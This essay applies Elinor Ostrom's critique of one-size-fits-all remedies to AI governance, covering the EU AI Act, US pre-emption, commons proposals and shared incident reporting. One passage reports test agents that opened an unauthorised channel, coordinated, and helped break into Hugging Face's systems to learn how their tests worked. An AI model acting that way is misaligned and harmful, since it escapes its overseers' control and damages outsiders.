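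The political scientist Arun Agrawal had already identified about 30 variables in earlier theories. He asked how research could build up knowledge if every study had to cover so many. Ostrom replied that studies did not have to cover them all, because social-ecological systems are partly *decomposable*, meaning that researchers can study some parts separately for many purposes. An analyst starts with a question, picks the second-tier variables that may bear on it, and goes deeper only into those. Hardin's story of the pasture uses 11 of the 51 variables, counting its outcome.

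### Can the framework predict anything?

Even a short selection of variables can produce more combinations than there are documented cases. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, but when Ostrom's colleagues screened 450 documents on irrigation, they found only 47 systems with enough reliable information to analyse. Most combinations will have no known example, so an adviser will rarely find a case just like the one at hand.

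Ostrom argued in her defence that a framework is not a theory. Ostrom and Cox describe frameworks as "meta-theoretical tools", which supply a common language for building and comparing theories. Predictions have to come from a theory that uses some of the framework's variables, as Hardin's does.

Epstein, Villamayor-Tomas and Schoon (2021), in *Institutional analysis*, describe Basurto and Ostrom's study of three Mexican fisheries for seabed species. Basurto and Ostrom expected fishers to organise where leadership was strong, where people trusted one another and depended on the fishery, and where the resource itself was favourable. Two communities met these conditions and organised, while the third lacked many of them and did not.

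The design principles helped to explain what happened next. The Seri community's system had all eight and lasted. The fishers of Peñasco lacked outside recognition of their right to organise and had no larger organisation to support them. They could not keep out boats from elsewhere, which rapidly depleted the stock. The comparison is useful to similar communities, which should probably seek legal recognition before outsiders arrive. But three fisheries are too few to separate the effects of leadership, trust and dependence.

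Another objection is that nobody can refute the claim that "it depends". This is true of the framework, because a list of variables contains no prediction. But specific claims made within it can fail, as the claim that guards improve forests did in the study of 95 Indian forests. The researchers' explanation, that causation ran the other way, is plausible but needs its own test, such as tracking forests before and after villagers hire a guard.

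Loose definitions make the design principles harder to refute. Ostrom's chapter for Ingram and Hong cites a study of Japanese irrigation systems that had no official rules on monitoring or graduated sanctions, and reports that the principles were "implicitly" present in most of them. In their 2009 working paper, Cox and colleagues cite the same study as an example of success without graduated sanctions. If an analyst can count unspoken disapproval as a sanction, almost any lasting community will satisfy the principle. Epstein and colleagues complain that researchers still lack clear guidelines for measuring the main variables, so their findings are hard to compare. One project has begun to address this by building a database with explicit definitions.

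### Who decides what fits?

The framework's 51 variables include property rights, conflicts and lobbying, but not power. The economist Jean-Philippe Platteau pointed out that a local elite may control a resource, take most of the benefits and bear few of the burdens. Ostrom answered that such a community does not satisfy the participation principle. Her answer defends the principle against the counterexample, but it does not show how poorer villagers could gain a say.

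Frances Cleaver, who studied water management in Zimbabwe, warned that people can formally participate while powerful locals or outside officials make the decisions. Cleaver and Tom Franks also argued that "institutions elude design". In their view, people improvise institutions from old and new customs and only partly choose the result. Cleaver and Franks call this process *bricolage*. An outsider who asks about rules may miss family ties or work-sharing arrangements that matter more. Cleaver wanted outside help to be more modest and better suited to the place, but did not reject it.

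The tests can also overlook power because of how they measure success. The 2010 review judges success by how well the environment was managed, so a village whose richest families saved the forest by shutting out the poor could qualify. Baggio and colleagues' stricter definition would exclude the village if this led to open conflict, but might not if the poor stayed quiet.

Researchers have tried to repair these faults. In 2009, Cox and colleagues adopted Morrow and Hull's wording of the right to organise, which covers threats from authorities inside the community as well as outside. Others have added political and economic power to an older framework of Ostrom's. These changes help, but a better list of variables cannot prevent powerful people from keeping control for themselves. Epstein and colleagues report that several attempts to move control to local communities failed for this reason.

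Powerful people may also have reasons to keep a panacea going. In *Moving beyond panaceas in fisheries governance* (2018), Oran Young and colleagues examined individual transferable quotas, which give fishers tradable shares of a total catch. They argued that such remedies can spread and persist despite poor results because simple stories make an easy answer plausible, some people gain from a policy while others bear the burden, and mental biases keep people from judging its effects accurately. More information about local conditions may correct a mistaken belief, but it gives a quota owner who profits from the policy no reason to abandon it. Young and colleagues proposed an online toolkit of checklists and case studies to help people find policies that suit their own fishery, but a hurried official could use those checklists as a template too.

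## What does the critique say about uniform rules for AI?

Ostrom studied natural resources and local public services such as policing. She died in 2012 without writing about AI governance, so every application of her critique to AI was made by other people. Her closest work on the subject was a 2007 book, edited with Charlotte Hess, that treats shared knowledge as a commons. *Governing AI* (Shackelford and Dockery, 2019) was an early attempt to apply polycentric governance to AI policy.

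"Uniform rules" can mean one authority or treaty for the whole world, one statute for many uses of AI, or one national rule that replaces state rules. The number of rule-makers is a poor guide to how well the rules fit the situations they govern, because a world authority could write separate rules for hospitals and banks, and fifty American states could all pass the same statute.

### Uniform proposals in late 2026

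A world authority is still only a proposal. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. His main reason, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), was that humanity must keep control of the technology. He also argued that countries could learn from one another if they were more open about serious incidents and near misses.

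Two days later, a UN committee approved a much weaker text, a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and that the United States and the European Union objected. Governments this divided about where to hold discussions are unlikely to agree on a strong authority within a year. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

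The EU's AI Act, already partly in force, is a single statute for many sectors. It bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from others and leaves the rest alone. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* described its aims as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and giving companies consistent rules across the EU's single market.

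Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but lawmakers amended it that year and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the new dates are December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act states its duties in general terms and presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. The European Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. This resembles Ostrom's complaint about vague remedies, because a hiring firm and a bank have known for two years that they will face the same general duties, but not what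 those duties will require of each.

In other respects the Act is a poor example of a blueprint. Its tiered rules vary with the risk, and by August 2027 each member state should have at least one "sandbox", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment also simplified duties for smaller organisations and added restrictions on harmful uses, such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Lawmakers were correcting the design as they learned, as David Korten had wanted aid programmes to do. But Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

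In the United States, the dispute is about *pre-emption*, which is when a national rule displaces state ones. Supporters argue that companies sell the same AI model in every state, and that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the bill would pre-empt state laws on AI *development*, which are only some of the state laws about AI.

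In exchange, the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Congress had not passed it by early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025.

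Of the three proposals, pre-emption conflicts most directly with Ostrom's argument about learning. While it lasts, no state can try a different rule for AI developers, so nobody can compare results. The three-year limit reduces this drawback, and the audits might produce information that no state could get alone. But her argument depends on states being able to run separate experiments. If a developer changes its model for everyone to satisfy California, the other 49 states get California's rule whether they want it or not.

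### Markets and local control can be panaceas too

People who would leave AI to the market, or decentralise all decisions about it, may also be recommending a panacea. They too should have to explain who will monitor the arrangement and what happens when it fails.

In *Governing the large language model commons*, Makridis and Ammons (2025) draw on Ostrom to recommend a form of property rights. They see a tragedy of the commons in AI training because companies use writers' work without paying, which weakens the incentive to produce more of it. They propose attaching a non-fungible token (NFT), a record of ownership on a shared digital ledger, to every piece of uploaded content. Developers could then buy the right to train on the content, and software could pay the owner automatically.

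Makridis and Ammons acknowledge that enforcement is a major gap. A token can record who owns an article, but it can't stop a company from copying the text. They propose that communities, arbitrators and courts fill this gap, and they warn that failures can "cascade across fragmented systems" without central coordination. Their full proposal is more than a market, but putting one kind of token on all content, from news reports to family photographs, looks a lot like a blueprint.

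Markets also work badly when the person harmed is not the customer. A company can switch suppliers if its coding assistant keeps breaking things, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool did not buy the tool and may not know it exists.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further towards decentralisation, citing Ostrom in support of moving from "centralized, one-size-fits-all alignment" to many institutions that compete to set the values of AI systems. (*Alignment* means making an AI system behave as people intend.) The paper proposes separating a model's capability from the layer of values on top, so that communities can choose their own layer. This might suit disagreements about manners or religion, but it offers less protection against a user who wants help with a cyberattack and would choose whichever layer permits it.

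Local control also has practical problems. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* describes a project in Malawi to build a voice-based system for reporting crises. Community councils are meant to oversee the data, the model updates and the decisions to deploy. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. Councils also take time to decide, while emergencies need quick responses, and gender, age and ethnicity affect how much influence people have. The project is at an early stage, so it is too soon to tell whether the councils will improve the system.

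### What other writers take from Ostrom

While the EU's law was still a draft, Gasser argued that AI governance was already polycentric in Ostrom's sense, because cities, states, companies, standards bodies and international organisations all made rules and none had final authority. Gasser also thought that differences in law and culture limit how well AI rules transfer from one country to another, which supports Ostrom's point about fit. But if AI governance is already polycentric, calling for polycentricity solves little, and the harder problem is getting the centres to work well together.

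The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* makes a similar case without using Ostrom's theory. It argues that fragmentation "is not a failure", and that people will increasingly work out AI governance where they use the technology, such as in banks, drug laboratories and city governments. It excludes infrastructure such as chips and data centres from this claim. Its emphasis on particular uses is close to Ostrom's, but she valued varied rules because people had fitted them to local conditions. Rules can also vary because governments are rivals or because lobbyists succeeded in only some places, so the persistence of fragmentation is not evidence that it works.

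*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) is about how AI systems behave rather than about statutes. Leibo and colleagues borrow the quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together many different pieces rather than seeing one deep truth more clearly. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics, and they therefore reject the goal of aligning AI with a single set of values.

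In one example, Leibo and colleagues compare a technical support assistant with an assistant for comedy writers. The same model could power both, but a mildly offensive joke may be acceptable only from the comedy assistant. A single standard would be too strict for comedy writing or too loose for technical support. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the behaviour of the systems they use, within wider social limits, and they want users, app developers, platforms and regulators to share authority. They support this with argument rather than experiments. The argument is persuasive about jokes, but deciding who sets the wider limits is harder, and most disputes about AI safety are about those limits.

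Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's ideas to the resources that go into AI. Garrido-Merchán argues that most writers imagine either companies owning these resources or a state regulating them, and neglect the possibility that the people who produce and depend on them could govern them together. The paper's taxonomy crosses five kinds of resource (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with Ostrom's eight design principles. Examples of shared governance include data cooperatives, whose members jointly control their data, and BigScience, a collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on public supercomputers.

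A grid like this is useful for finding gaps. An analyst might notice, for example, that a data cooperative has clear membership but no cheap way to settle disputes. But analysts could also repeat the irrigation reformers' mistake of treating a full row of ticks as proof that an institution works.

Ostrom's evidence is all about people, so it may not apply to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that principles from human institutions "cannot simply be assumed to work" for them. The Nepali cow jail worked because everyone knew whose cow was in it and the farmer had to go on living among them. Operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent, which weakens reputation and punishment. Törnberg therefore wants an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent.

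Törnberg's opening example shows that agents can organise themselves effectively and cause harm by doing so. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how the tests worked. This much cooperation would usually benefit a fishery, but here it helped the agents harm outsiders.

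Törnberg proposes testing institutions by running matched populations of agents under different rules. For instance, one population of research agents might publish under the rules of human science, while an identical one must review others' work to earn the right to submit papers. Törnberg also describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents, as a place where researchers could vary and observe such rules.

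Researchers can test rules on AI agents much as Ostrom tested them on people in her laboratory experiments. This avoids the main weakness of her field comparisons, because a researcher can give identical agents different rules and repeat the test many times. The approach is still at the research stage, and results from one model may not hold for its successor.

### Is AI a common-pool resource?

Some parts of AI resemble the shared resources Ostrom studied. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed that countries share regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. An hour on a chip is like an hour of water from a canal, because nobody else can use it. The members of such a pool would have to decide who gets a turn, who pays for repairs and who checks for cheating. The analogy is imperfect because keeping people out of a computer with a password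 is much cheaper than keeping them out of a forest with a fence. Data centres that draw on the same river or overloaded electricity grid are a closer match.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, a million people can copy them without leaving less for anyone else, unlike herders who share a pasture. If the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies, and limiting how much each user takes would not change that.

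Garrido-Merchán accepts that copying data does not use it up, but argues that hosting, documenting and maintaining it uses up labour and equipment. This is true, and explains why an open project can collapse when its few volunteers get tired. But nearly everything needs upkeep, so by this test almost anything would be a commons. The argument also concerns whether the project survives, while most proposed AI rules concern harm to other people.

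That difference matters because Ostrom's 1990 book left out cases in which users could seriously harm outsiders. Farmers who share a canal have good reasons to restrain themselves, because they will run short of water if they don't. A company whose model helps criminals rob people in another country has much weaker reasons to restrain itself.

Companies can also move to places with lax rules, much as the "roving bandits" moved from coast to coast. But the EU's AI Act still applies to a company that moves away if it sells into the EU. Hospitals and employers cannot easily move. Model training is easier to relocate, so local rules are more likely to work for the use of AI than for its development.

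Finally, some failures may be irreversible. If one badly governed laboratory could cause a worldwide disaster, AI would be more like the villages' shared sea wall than like Ostrom's divided coast. Many independent authorities would then be more dangerous than one, unless each was much less likely to fail.

### Central rules and the polycentric reply

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the case for central rules in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international regimes. A central body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work. If well designed, it could also stop governments and companies from taking each issue to whichever forum suits them. But it might be slow and brittle, and strict rules could discourage countries from joining. They concluded that much depends on how the body is designed,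 and that getting stuck with an inadequate one could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

More recent advocates put greater weight on catastrophe. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, instead of "waiting for another warning shot". These arguments seriously challenge Ostrom's view of policies as experiments, because she relied on failures small enough for people to survive and learn from.

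Advocates of polycentric governance reply that common minimum rules can coexist with varied local ones. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which cites Ostrom, argues that treaties and standards bodies can coordinate countries on existential risks and basic rights "without demanding global uniformity". Makridis and Ammons similarly reserve higher-level intervention for serious harm to outsiders and violations of rights.

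Robinson and Üzümcü's own comparison with disease fits this reply fairly well. Countries must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency, but they run their hospitals very differently. This precedent supports having a few binding common rules more clearly than it supports having a single authority write all the rules.

The reply is less convincing about how countries would agree on the minimum and enforce it. Leibo and colleagues point out that every country benefits when others make AI safer, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. A minimum that most countries observe would prevent most ordinary harms, but it might not prevent a catastrophe caused by a single country outside the agreement. Rivals can sometimes reach narrow agreements, though. The Center on International Cooperation reports one between the United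 States and China on AI incidents.

### A worked example: reporting serious incidents

Suppose a country requires every organisation that supplies or uses an AI system to report serious incidents to one national register. Each report must identify the model and its version, describe what happened and estimate how many people it affected. The same duty has to work for both a medical chatbot and a hiring tool.

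If the chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a blood thinner, a doctor may discover the mistake within days, and that one case is enough to justify a report. The hiring tool's failures are much harder to see. If it shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 equally qualified women, each rejected woman gets an ordinary rejection letter. Only someone who compares the two rates (20% and 12%) will see that women are shortlisted at 60% of the men's rate. US enforcement agencies have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign.

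| | Medical chatbot | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm comes to light | One injured patient | Statistics on many applicants |
| Who is likely to notice | A doctor, pharmacist or relative | An auditor with the employer's records |
| What should trigger a report | A death or serious injury linked to the advice | An audit that finds a large unexplained gap |
| Suitable sector rules | Clinical tests before release; a human takes over in emergencies | Regular audits; applicants can ask for a human review |

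If the law defined a serious incident as a death or injury, no harm from the hiring tool would ever count. If the law relied on yearly audits, the chatbot could hurt many patients before anybody reported it. So the health and employment regulators should each define what triggers a report, but use the same form and register.

Leaving the register to each sector as well would make it harder to trace failures that cross sectors, because the chatbot and the hiring tool may run on the same underlying model. If an update makes that model more likely to invent facts, the health regulator will see strange medical advice and the employment regulator will see false claims about applicants. Neither will have much reason to suspect a common cause until both sets of reports show the same version number. A shared register would also help regions that try different rules learn from one another, because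 they would count failures in the same way.

Ostrom's questions about monitoring and penalties still apply. Companies will be tempted to hide incidents if a first report brings a large fine, so a late first report might bring only a warning, with heavy penalties kept for deliberate concealment. A small clinic may also need a shorter form than a large AI company. Because people file reports only after something has gone wrong, the register cannot be the main protection against an irreversible disaster. That protection would have to come from common minimum rules that apply before release, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities.
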